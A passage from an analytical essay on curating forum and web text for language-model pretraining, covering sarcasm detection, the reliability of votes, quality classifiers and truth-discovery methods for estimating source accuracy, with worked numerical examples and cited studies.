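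SARC also allows a fairer test of account history than the Twitter data, because every author in it knows the mark. Kolchinski and Potts gave a text classifier the author's counts of marked and unmarked comments in the training data as extra input. In r/politics, where 3.06 percent of comments carried the mark, this raised the average of the F1 scores for the two classes from 58.7 to 64.7 on a 100-point scale. In r/AskReddit, where the rate was 0.53 percent, the score rose only from 56.9 to 57.7. On a sample from all of Reddit, half of it sarcastic, the counts lowered the result slightly, from 74.8 to 74.0. An author's record therefore helps less than the Twitter figures suggest, and it helps most within one forum.

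Raw counts are misleading for new accounts. If one of an account's two comments is a joke, that is poor evidence that half its future comments will be. A common correction mixes the account's record with the forum's average:

$$\hat r = \frac{k + m\,r_0}{n + m}$$

Here $k$ of the author's $n$ posts are known jokes, $r_0$ is the forum's average joke rate, and $m$ is the number of posts that average counts for. If $r_0$ is 5 percent and $m$ is 20, the account with one joke in two posts gets an estimate of 9 percent, and an account with 60 jokes in 100 posts gets 51 percent.

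An account's estimated joke rate is only as accurate as the record of its known jokes. A deadpan satirist who never writes "/s" and posts in serious forums may have no known jokes, and neither may an account that someone has built up to look respectable. Many people also joke in one subreddit and give careful advice in another, so separate rates for each forum make more sense than one for the whole account. A low joke rate suggests only that the author means what they write, which may still be false.

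### When readers and authors disagree

Developers without marks or hashtags can pay people to label posts, but readers are unreliable judges of what an author meant. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic tweet of their own and three sincere ones. The users also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it sincerely. After a linguist checked the answers, 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere tweets remained, none with the usual sarcasm hashtags.

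Three outside annotators then judged each tweet in a test set by majority vote. They missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, or 30 percent. Of the 111 tweets they called sarcastic, 50 were sincere. Labels from the tweets' writers are the most trustworthy of these kinds because only the writer knows what was intended. But they are slow to collect, and people chose which tweets to submit, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common sarcasm is.

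On the *iSarcasm* tweets, the best existing detector reached an F1 of 0.364, against 0.616 for human annotators. The same detector had scored 0.874 on hashtag data. Sarcasm is rarer in *iSarcasm*, which lowers F1, but this can't fully explain the drop, because detectors scored up to 0.741 on an older set of 1,832 tweets in which annotators had also marked about a fifth as sarcastic. Detectors trained on tagged or obvious sarcasm seem to learn an easy variety of it.

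### What language models change

The detectors in those studies were small, and a developer today would try a large language model first. *RAM-SD* (2026) describes such models as the current frontier in sarcasm detection, but also as sensitive to the wording of the prompt and weak on cultural nuance. *The Register Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did worse on the SarcasmBench benchmark than smaller models trained specifically for the task, and that asking a model to reason step by step can make it less accurate. In *MuVaC* (2026), general models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 did worse than specialised methods on sarcasm in recorded dialogue. The paper attributes this to the missing tone of voice, which written posts also lack.

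All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their results are better read as a lower bound on what current models can do. A stronger model still can't recover facts missing from its input, but it may make better use of the context it is given. *The Register Gap* cites work in which retrieving background information improved sarcasm detection by up to 9.87 percent.

Even tiny models respond to context. *Emo-H2A* (2026), a project that uses a language model's internal state to control a robot's face, placed identical positive remarks after good and bad events. In a model with half a billion parameters, the internal reading of the key word's positivity averaged 0.22 lower after bad events than after good ones. The reading was also lower after bad events in a model with 3 billion parameters. The experiment didn't test whether either model could identify sarcasm, but it suggests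 that attaching the parent comment is worthwhile even when a small model does the filtering.

Local humour remains difficult to recognise. A pilot study in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) found that models identified satirical devices more accurately in American news satire than in Australian satire. *The Register Gap* notes that Nigerian writers can signal sarcasm by switching from standard English into Pidgin, a signal the usual benchmarks don't cover. A filter built on those benchmarks could easily miss such jokes or mistake sincere Pidgin for sarcasm.

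### How often a flag is right

Jokes are a minority of posts in most forums, so a detector that does well on a balanced test can still be wrong about most of the real posts it flags. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 5 percent are jokes, and a detector catches 85 percent of the jokes but also flags 15 percent of the sincere posts. It flags 425 jokes and 1,425 sincere posts, so only 23 percent of its flags are correct. If half the posts were jokes, 85 percent of its flags would be correct.

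If the developer removes every flagged post, 75 jokes remain among 8,150 posts, and the share of jokes falls from 5 percent to 0.9 percent, but this also removes 15 percent of the sincere posts. If the developer instead gives flagged posts a weight of 0.2, jokes make up 1.9 percent of the remaining weight, and the loss of sincere text is equivalent to removing 1,140 posts.

Down-weighting flagged posts gives up about 3.4 sincere posts for each joke, the same ratio as removing them. Either is worthwhile only if a joke does more than 3.4 times as much harm as a sincere post does good. The advantage of down-weighting is that mistakes are less final. If the only post explaining how to repair a discontinued boiler is wrongly flagged, removal loses it for certain, while a lower weight leaves it a chance of appearing in training. The weight can also depend on how reliable the flag is. A flag that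 is right 23 percent of the time hardly justifies a weight of 0, whereas the "/s" mark, which is right 99 percent of the time, justifies any treatment the developer prefers.

The forum's name helps here because it changes the base rate. If a share $b$ of a forum's posts are jokes, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.85\,b}{0.85\,b + 0.15\,(1-b)}$$

At the rates of marked sarcasm in SARC, 15 percent of this detector's flags would be correct in r/politics and 3 percent in r/AskReddit. In a hypothetical forum where 90 percent of posts are jokes, 98 percent of its flags would be correct. Flagging every post there based on the forum's name alone would already be correct 90 percent of the time, so the detector adds most in mixed forums.

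### Glue on pizza and rocks for lunch

The best-known case of software repeating jokes as serious advice began in May 2024, when Google brought AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes above the search results, to everyone in the United States. One overview recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the advice to an 11-year-old comment by a Reddit user. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, reported that another overview recommended eating rocks for their minerals, apparently based on an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion.

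404 Media blamed indiscriminate scraping and connected the glue answer to Google's data licence with Reddit. But in a blog post that month, Google wrote that AI Overviews don't answer from training data alone; they search the web and summarise what they find. Almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious pages dealt with the question. A geology software company had republished the satire, and the overview linked to its copy.

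Google had an interest in defending its model, but later events fit its account. Roytburg relays a report that the glue answer reappeared in June, now citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake. The new citation is easiest to explain if the system was reading current pages. Both errors came from retrieval at the time of answering, and nobody has shown that either answer came from training. A perfect joke filter on the pretraining data would not have kept these pages out of the search results.

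Context could have helped at the retrieval stage, at least with the glue comment, which still had its thread and its author's other posts. For the rocks article, the web address was misleading. A geology company seems like a good source on rocks, so a system that weighted sources by subject might have ranked the company's copy above The Onion's original.

Google responded with more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited satire and humour in overviews, restricted the use of forum posts where they could mislead, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of question. The marketing firm BrightEdge estimated that the share of searches with an overview had fallen from 84 to 15 percent, but Google disputed this figure.

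Such errors have continued. TechSpot described a 2025 case in which an AI Overview presented a Welsh town's world record for roundabouts as fact. The record came from a 2020 April Fools' story. The journalist who wrote it labelled it as a joke the next day, but a larger publication ran it as news and refused to take it down. According to a Futurism report summarised in AInauten's *Google’s AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities*, overviews described creatures and objects from a collaborative horror fiction project as real in at least 20 cases. The stories imitate official case files, so their style does little to show that they are fiction.

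eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026) reports an experiment by the BBC's Thomas Germain which shows that a text's description of itself is unreliable. Germain published a page that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Within a day, Google's AI products and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Sometimes the chatbots said it might be a joke. After Germain added the words "this is not satire", they seemed for a while to take the page more seriously.

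General accuracy has improved. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that in a test of 4,326 searches by the start-up Oumi, the share of correct overviews rose from 85 to 91 percent after Google upgraded the underlying model. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent. Google says the study has "serious holes". Shopifreaks' *Google’s AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026) adds that Reddit was the fourth most cited source in that test, so forum posts still matter a great deal. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots and search engines handled questions built on false premises surprisingly well. These tests don't count jokes separately, so the evidence that systems still treat jokes as fact consists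 of individual cases.

### What a model loses without jokes

Removing jokes from pretraining could make this kind of error more likely. A search assistant has to recognise satire in the pages it retrieves, and a model that had never read The Onion would be less likely to notice that a page in praise of eating rocks is a parody. Assistants also need to understand sarcasm from users, such as the complaint "great, it deleted my files again". An ablation could measure the effect by testing models on tweets labelled by their authors and on satirical pages in search results. The gap between American and Australian satire would fit the idea that exposure matters, but it could have other causes.

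A filter is also likely to remove the wrong jokes. It catches obvious jokes and those marked "/s", but misses the deadpan ones that a model could most easily mistake for advice. The marked comments may be the most instructive, because they pair a sentence that looks sincere with the author's statement that it isn't. A developer could keep those at full weight, with the "/s" intact, and give low weights only to jokes that have been separated from the thread, forum or byline that showed they were jokes.

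## Checking whether well-rated, earnest posts are true

Suppose a collection of 1,000 posts contains 100 jokes, 90 of them false if taken literally, and 900 earnest posts, 270 of them false. In total, 360 posts, or 36 percent, are false. If a developer could identify and remove every joke, that would eliminate only a quarter of the false posts, and 30 percent of the remaining posts would still be false.

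The result depends on how often each kind of post is wrong. If jokes make up a share $j$ of the posts, and $f_J$ and $f_E$ are the false shares among jokes and earnest posts, removing the jokes lowers the overall false share by

$$j\,(f_J - f_E)$$

With jokes at 10 percent of posts, some other error rates give these results:

| False among jokes | False among earnest posts | False overall, before | False overall, after |
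|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 30% | 36% | 30% |
| 90% | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| 20% | 30% | 29% | 30% |

Removing jokes is well worthwhile in a forum where earnest posters are nearly always right, because jokes account for two thirds of the falsehoods there. Removing them makes little difference where earnest posters are usually wrong. In the last row, most of the jokes are true, like the one about the homing pigeon, and removing them makes the collection slightly worse.

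Few researchers have measured how common misinformation is on real forums. *Using Machine Learning–Based Approaches for the Detection and Classification of Human Papillomavirus* reports that three annotators read 2,200 randomly chosen Reddit posts about the HPV vaccine and labelled 18 percent as misinformation. The annotators agreed only moderately, so the figure is uncertain.

To get below 30 percent in the invented collection, the developer needs a signal that separates true earnest posts from false ones. Votes are the obvious candidate. If the developer weights posts by votes, and false posts get on average $r$ times as many votes as true ones, the false share becomes

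$$\frac{r f_E}{r f_E + (1 - f_E)}$$

If $r$ is 1, the share stays at 30 percent. It falls to 18 percent if false posts get half as many votes as true ones, and rises to 46 percent if they get twice as many. The same formula works for a cut-off or an acceptance mark, with $r$ as the ratio of the two pass rates.

### Programming answers

Votes should be a fairly good guide to correctness on Stack Overflow, the programming site of the Stack Exchange network, because readers can run the code before they vote. Fischer, Wang and colleagues examined 1,429 answers containing Java security code in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019). They chose code that appeared on the site in at least two near-identical versions, and labelled it by hand against a list of known faults, such as trusting every security certificate or using the broken hash function MD5. By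 that standard, 644 answers, or 45 percent, were insecure.

Acceptance was almost no guide to whether an answer was secure. Askers had accepted 38 percent of the secure answers and 37 percent of the insecure ones, so keeping only accepted answers would lower the insecure share from 45.1 to 44.6 percent.

Insecure answers had an average score of 14 and secure ones 5, but a test that compares the two groups by rank found no significant difference (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably account for the gap in the averages. A simple score cut-off would therefore do little good or harm, but weighting by raw score would give the insecure answers about 70 percent of the total weight. The logarithmic score that developers have used for Stack Exchange answers would reduce that share.

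Fischer and colleagues conclude that an author's reputation is unreliable too, although users with high reputations gave insecure answers somewhat less often. Of 208 answers by users with at least 20,000 reputation points, 34 percent were insecure, compared with 47 percent of the rest. (The paper's introduction gives different counts for these high-reputation users, 26 of 72, but a similar share.)

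The researchers suggest that people voted for insecure code because it was simple and made the error message go away. A common fix for a failed secure connection is to turn off the check that failed. The program then runs, as the asker wanted, and someone testing the code sees nothing wrong. In the largest group of insecure near-copies, askers had accepted 13 of the 32 answers, and only six had a comment mentioning the vulnerability.

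The problem extends beyond security. *Are code examples on an online Q&A forum reliable?* used an automatic checker on 217,818 Stack Overflow posts and found that 31 percent might misuse a programming interface in ways that could crash a program or leak resources. Accepted and upvoted posts were not necessarily more reliable.

Some answers are wrong because software has changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, collected 52,177 answers on which a commenter had used a word such as "deprecated" or "outdated". They checked a sample of 669 and found that a quarter were not obsolete. Askers had accepted 44.1 percent of the flagged answers, but the study doesn't compare that with the acceptance rate of up-to-date answers, so it gives no value for $r$. Users updated only 20.5 percent of the answers confirmed as obsolete, and the researchers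 found no case in which an asker moved the acceptance mark to a newer answer.

Most of the flagged answers were probably already out of date when posted, before readers approved them, since 58.4 percent got their warning within 24 hours. Obsolete answers aren't always false, though, and 63.8 percent of the confirmed cases still worked for people with older software. Developers can use the comments to find obsolete answers. About three in four replies containing "deprecated" correctly identify one, which is enough to justify giving the answer a lower weight, or at least keeping the reply attached to it. This method will find few of them, because even for node.js, the worst-affected topic, commenters had flagged only 0.36 percent of answers.

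### Health and legal advice

Readers can't test a diagnosis as easily as they can run code. In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023) took 300 posts from two Reddit skin-care forums, each with a photograph and a request for a diagnosis. They showed three dermatologists the photograph, the poster's description and the most upvoted comment that named a condition. In 31 percent of cases, the comment's diagnosis matched none of the dermatologists' diagnoses. The average accuracy rating was 3.28 out of 5.

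A mismatch isn't always an error, because the dermatologists were unanimous on only 52.3 percent of the posts. Seeing the comment alongside the photograph may also have biased some of their diagnoses towards it. The study does show that top-voted diagnoses are far from reliable, but it can't show whether they were better than the lower-rated ones, because the dermatologists didn't grade those.

The same paper quotes these forums' rules, which ask users to report harmful advice but add that "well-intended but incorrect advice should not be reported". This is reasonable for a friendly forum, but it means that earnest errors should leave no trace in moderation records, whether reports or removals.

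Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016), in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, found more encouraging results. Eight doctors and nine people without medical training rated 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit, Mumsnet and the health site Patient. Totals ran from 5 (best) to 25 (worst), and 63 of the 78 complete assessments fell between 5 and 15. But the assessors rated whole threads, where a later reply can correct an earlier one, and a training pipeline that splits threads into separate comments can separate an error from its correction.

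In this study, the same four doctors and three parents rated two of the Reddit threads on chickenpox. The doctors gave the thread about recognising the disease a poor average of 18, and the one about vaccination a good average of 9.8. The parents gave the two threads nearly the same average, 12.3 and 12.7. Seven people and two threads prove very little, but we would expect this pattern if laypeople can't tell good medical advice from bad. Most voters are laypeople, so if that is the case, adding more of their votes would not fix the problem.

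Evidence on legal advice is thinner. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied how Reddit users reacted to legal advice written by AI. In legal forums, 65.9 percent of the reactions discussed the legal substance, but posts drew only 2.5 reactions on average. The study relies on users' own accounts, and the legal outcomes are unverified, so it can't show whose advice was right. It suggests that the most careful checking happens where few people are around to vote, so a minimum vote count could easily discard those threads.

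### Where votes do help

Votes are a better guide to accuracy for political news. In *Political Bias and Factualness in News Sharing*, Weld, Glenski and Althoff (2021) analysed all 559 million links submitted to Reddit between January 2015 and August 2019, including 35 million links to news. They used outlet ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Links to outlets with extreme bias or low factual standards received 20 percent fewer upvotes than links to more neutral or more factual ones. In the invented collection, an $r$ of 0.8 would lower the false share from 30 to about 25.5 percent. However, the ratings apply to whole outlets, so they misclassify true stories from low-rated outlets and false stories from high-rated ones.

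Weld and colleagues also found that 99 percent of the extreme or low-factual links were in 0.5 percent of communities. They report that news links in general were even more concentrated, so the same few communities presumably carry most of the good journalism too. Weighting by forum instead of by votes could therefore reduce the weight of both.

Bond and Garrett (2023), in *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit*, judged individual claims, using political news posts from 2016 to 2018 where a commenter had linked to a verdict from PolitiFact, Snopes or the Washington Post's fact-checker. Posts with a true verdict drew an average of 930 comments, and those with a false verdict drew 582. The true posts also got nearly twice as many upvotes, according to Tech Newsday's *Fact checked Reddit stories gets more upvotes*. This $r$ of about a half is by far the best result for votes in any of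 these studies.

This result may not carry over to other posts. Bond and Garrett identified stories through fact-checks linked in the comments, and they found that activity dropped quickly once a comment had called a story false. Some voters had probably read the verdict before they voted, so the score partly reflects the work of professional fact-checkers. Sites like Snopes don't check advice about rashes or Java certificates, so voters on those posts have no such verdict to read. The sample also leaves out stories so plainly true or false that nobody linked a fact-check.

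On social media more generally, the relationship between quality and popularity can even reverse. PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news* reports that, among posts by the same user, links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7 percent more engagement than links to high-quality ones. Comparing posts by the same user removes any advantage reputable sites get from being shared by people with larger followings. Engagement, unlike a Reddit score, doesn't subtract downvotes, which may explain part of the disagreement.

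Votes seem to be some evidence that a claim is true when many voters can check it, or when someone has checked it for them. A developer could reasonably give votes more weight in political news than in security or medicine, ideally after measuring $r$ on a few hundred hand-checked posts from each subject.

### The news test of GPT-3's filter

Quality classifiers stand in for votes on pages that have none, so it matters whether their scores also reflect accuracy. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, using the same kinds of training examples but with an open replica of WebText. Their copy classified text with 91.7 percent accuracy. They used it to score 9,900 articles from news outlets with high factuality ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones.

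They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). Because the samples are large, that p-value implies, for the test they used, that the shares of reliable and unreliable articles passing the filter differed by at most about 2 percentage points at any cut-off. Changing the threshold would therefore leave the mix practically the same.

The filter's scores did depend strongly on topic, length and pronouns. Among opinion pieces in American high school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. An unreliable news site that publishes long, third-person articles about politics has all the traits that raised scores here.

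The examples of good text may be part of the explanation. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) examined documents that appear in both WebText and an open copy of it, and found that at least 272,000, about 12 percent, came from news sites of low or mixed reliability. Those pages had met WebText's 3-karma threshold, and a classifier trained on them as examples of good text learns to treat their style as good.

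Labels from people can also fail to measure truth. *Fact Checking in Community Forums* (2018) discusses an existing dataset from the Qatar Living forum, where annotators marked an answer as good if it tried to address the question, whether or not it was true. The researchers had to add separate labels for truth. A classifier trained on the original labels would learn to find answers that stay on topic.

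### Misconceptions that many people share

A model trained to predict text will reproduce a false belief if enough people have written it down. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such errors imitative falsehoods and presents 817 questions designed to provoke them. One of the questions is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" Many people sincerely answer that you will get arthritis, so that answer is likely to follow the question in web text.

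The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58 percent of the questions, against 94 percent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard, dropping many that GPT-3 answered correctly, so the 58 percent isn't an estimate of its general accuracy.

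These results are dated. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that most of the improvement came from later training on human feedback. Current assistants correct most of the famous misconceptions in the test, and the results of NPR's 2026 test of questions with false premises are consistent with this. TruthfulQA has also become a less reliable measure. Its questions and answers have been public for five years, and in 2025 its creators released a new multiple-choice version because models could do well on the old one by spotting the odd answer out. For a developer choosing pretraining data, the GPT-4 result matters more than any current score, because the later training fixed errors that people had thought to look for, and an obscure misconception about boilers may never come up.

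### When errors scatter

Developers may not need to worry much about false posts whose mistakes differ, because correct answers to a question tend to agree. Suppose 100 posts answer a question, 40 of them correctly, and the 60 wrong ones are spread evenly over 12 mistakes, so each mistake appears five times. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 40 percent and each mistake 5 percent, so its most likely answer is right even though most of its sources were wrong. But if 50 of the 60 wrong posts make the same mistake, the model's most likely answer is that mistake.

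Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training adds anything to this counting effect. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in the other every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. He compared the probability each model assigned to the correct solution with the combined probability it assigned to all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution exactly 50 percent.

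With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59 percent. Smaller models showed no preference on this measure. With the consistent false rule the figure was 48.8 percent, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50 percent to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. So the models modestly favoured the truth when errors were random, but not when they followed this rule. The models did favour correct solutions over a single false rule of a different design, so it remains unclear which properties of a false rule prevent that preference.

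When solutions following the false rule outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons, and at four to one it did so in 90 percent. Random errors misled the model far less. Even with four of them for every correct solution, it gave the correct one 36 percent of the probability, compared with the 20 percent it would have given by copying the proportions in its training data.

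The pattern for consistent errors also held in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs, and mixed the altered paragraphs with the originals. The models preferred the true paragraph in fewer than half of the comparisons. His largest models had about 3 billion parameters, and he makes no claims about commercial models, which are much bigger and can check a claim against many related facts. But related facts can't reliably expose a misconception if people repeat those wrongly too.

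The argument from scattered errors therefore fails for the falsehoods that spread best on forums. Users had pasted the insecure Java code, for example, from answer to answer. Groups of near-copies averaged 3.8 versions when the code was insecure and 3.0 when it was secure. Removing exact duplicates would not catch a misconception that fifty people have put in their own words, and weighting by votes would give it more weight if readers like it.

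Jokes are probably less dangerous in this respect. Apart from copypasta, people try not to tell the same joke as everyone else, so false claims made as jokes should vary more than sincere ones. Removing jokes would therefore remove many of the errors that correct text could most easily have outweighed in training. Errors repeated across many posts would remain, and to reduce their weight a developer needs to know how often each source's claims are correct, which can't be determined from its votes.

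## Estimating a source's accuracy from its claims

An alternative to counting votes is to check some of a source's claims and assume that its other claims are about as accurate. The source can be a website, a forum or a single account.

Suppose that half of the 900 earnest posts in the earlier example come from careful authors, who are wrong 10 percent of the time, and half from careless ones, who are wrong 50 percent of the time. Overall, 30 percent are false, as before. A developer who can tell the two groups apart and gives the careless authors a weight of 0.2 cuts the false share to about 17 percent. This works only because the authors differ in accuracy; if they were all wrong 30 percent of the time, weighting by author would not change the false share.

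### Weighing sources that disagree

Suppose several sources answer the same yes-or-no question independently, and the developer knows each one's accuracy $A$, the probability that it is right. Each answer then gets the weight

$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A}$$

and the side with the larger total wins. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that this rule is optimal under these conditions.

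A source with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of $\ln 9 = 2.20$, and one with an accuracy of 0.6 has a weight of $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$. If one source of the first kind says yes and two of the second kind say no, the total weight is 2.20 for yes and 0.81 for no. The difference is $\ln 4$, so if yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 4 to 1 for yes, a probability of 80 percent. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is right less often has a negative weight, because its yes is evidence for no.

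Suppose six posts say no, each with an accuracy of 0.6, but five of them are copies of the sixth. A program that counts them as independent gives them a total of 2.43, more than the 2.20 for yes, and puts the probability of no at 56 percent. The copies add no information, so the program should count only the original, which makes the odds 6 to 1 for yes, a probability of 86 percent.

Many questions have more than one possible wrong answer. If there are $n$, all equally likely, the weight becomes $\ln\frac{nA}{1-A}$. For a source with an accuracy of 0.6, the weight is 2.7 with ten possible wrong answers, compared with 0.41 with only one. Agreement counts for more because independent sources would rarely pick the same mistake. The formula doesn't hold for popular misconceptions, which make one wrong answer more likely than the others.

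### When nobody knows the accuracies

A developer usually knows neither how accurate the sources are nor which claims are true. Truth discovery, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe as combining conflicting information by estimating each source's reliability, works out both together. The idea goes back at least to Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to know how often different observers made mistakes in patients' records when nobody had the true answers. A common version of the loop has four steps:

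1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. Use the accuracies to calculate the probability that each answer is true.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose sites X, Y and Z each answer ten yes-or-no questions. All three agree on five, Z disagrees with the other two on four, and Y disagrees with the other two on one. After one round, the estimated accuracies are 0.89 for X, 0.83 for Y and 0.65 for Z. After two rounds, they are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.59.

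The loop produced these figures without checking any answers. If it keeps running, the figure for X approaches 1, because the other two sites never outvoted it. X may be very accurate, or it may share every common misconception.

### Finding the copies

Copying makes the loop worse, because a site that many others copy looks accurate. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only the first source is right about all five. The third is wrong about three, and the fourth and fifth copy it with a few changes. A simple majority vote therefore gets three employers wrong.

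The method detects copying by looking for shared mistakes. Independent sources may agree on a true value because both are right, but they rarely make the same mistake. Suppose sources are wrong 20 percent of the time, each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier takes 80 percent of its values from the original. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability $0.2^2/10 = 0.004$. If one copies from the other, the probability is about 0.16. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 40, while a shared true value multiplies them by only 1.2 and a disagreement divides them by 5.

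Identifying shared mistakes requires knowing which values are false, so copy detection has to be part of the loop. In the example, the method had identified all five employers correctly by the fourth round. By the eleventh, it estimated the first source's accuracy at 0.97 and the fifth's at 0.21, though both estimates had started out equal.

A probable copier still counts as part of a vote, since it may have added or checked something of its own. If the six posts in the earlier example had certainly copied from one another, and the copiers took 80 percent of their material, the six together would count as 1.25 votes. The accurate source would win again, at 84 percent.

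*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) tested methods of this kind on 2011 data from 55 stock websites and 38 flight websites. Taking the most common value gave the right answer for 86.4 percent of the flight data, and removing known copies raised this to 92.7 percent. One group of four flight sites that shared data averaged only 53 percent accuracy. Among the stock sites, most of the copying was from an accurate supplier, and removing copies raised the result only from 90.8 to 92.3 percent.

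Weighting sources by estimated accuracy could give worse results than a simple vote. TruthFinder, which ignores copying apart from a general discount, got 79.3 percent of the flight data right, well below the simple vote. The researchers explain that groups of copiers dominated the values, so the copiers seemed accurate and the sites with the true values seemed inaccurate. A method with copy detection reached 94.3 percent. But on the stock data it did slightly worse than the simple vote, because it treated values very close to the truth as shared mistakes.

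When Li and colleagues gave the methods source accuracies measured against known answers, every method beat the simple vote on both datasets. A developer would gain a similar advantage by checking a sample of claims from the largest sources by hand instead of starting every source at an accuracy of 0.8.

Copying is harder to detect in forum posts than in flight tables because people can make the same mistake independently. Two accounts that both say glass is a slow liquid may never have read each other's posts. If nine out of ten people who are wrong about a question make the same mistake, sharing that mistake multiplies the odds of copying by less than 5 instead of 40. Speed is another obstacle, since the basic method compares every pair of sources. In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, Li, Dong and colleagues report that copy detection can make truth finding 10 to 100 times slower, and they aim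 to speed up the detection.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

Google's *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) is the largest published attempt to score websites this way. It used 16 programs, called extractors, to turn text on web pages into simple facts, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). A simple loop would lower an accurate page's score whenever an extractor misread it, and the extractors made far more mistakes than the pages did.

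The researchers therefore estimated separately whether a page makes a claim and whether the claim is true. Their example has eight pages and five extractors. Four of the pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Together, the extractors report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, an apparent tie.

To break the tie, the model estimates how often each extractor reports a fact that is on the page ($R$) and how often it reports one that isn't ($Q$). Each report gets a weight of $\ln(R/Q)$. For the best extractor, $R$ is 0.99 and $Q$ is 0.01, which gives a weight of 4.6. The worst extractor is equally likely to report a fact whether or not it is on the page, so its reports have a weight of zero. The model also counts an extractor's failure to report a fact as evidence. After estimating what the pages contain, it gives "USA" a probability of 99.5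 percent, assuming that every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and that there are ten possible wrong answers.

The full dataset had 2.8 billion facts from over 2 billion pages. Only about 119 million pages and 5.6 million of the 26 million websites had at least five correctly extracted facts, by the model's estimate. For pages with too little data, the researchers could pool facts from the same site. They did not include copy detection, and checking every pair of those 5.6 million sites for copying would take nearly 16 trillion comparisons.

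The researchers compared the accuracy scores of 2,000 random websites with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's standing based on the links to it, and found the two almost unrelated. They then checked ten facts from each of 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy.

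This is good evidence that popularity and accuracy differ, and that a high accuracy score is informative. The evidence is weaker for low scores, because the researchers did not similarly check a random sample of low-scoring sites. Some high scores also came from trivial facts. For example, a site about Hindi films can be right thousands of times by stating that each film is in Hindi.

Forums often scored poorly. The researchers' example is a Yahoo Answers page that says the Welsh actress Catherine Zeta-Jones is from New Zealand. But a low score for a whole forum also reduces the weight of its correct answers, including any from members who are nearly always right. Scoring each account separately would avoid this if the accounts made enough claims to check.

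### Ratings from outside

For news, developers can use third-party ratings, such as those from Media Bias/Fact Check, which Weld and colleagues used for Reddit's news links. NewsGuard also rates news outlets, on a 100-point scale. In February 2023, it announced that it would license its ratings to AI companies in a machine-readable format, according to *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026).

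Sibarium, writing in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, objects that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources. The broadcaster Newsmax has also objected to its rating, according to Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which sides with NewsGuard.

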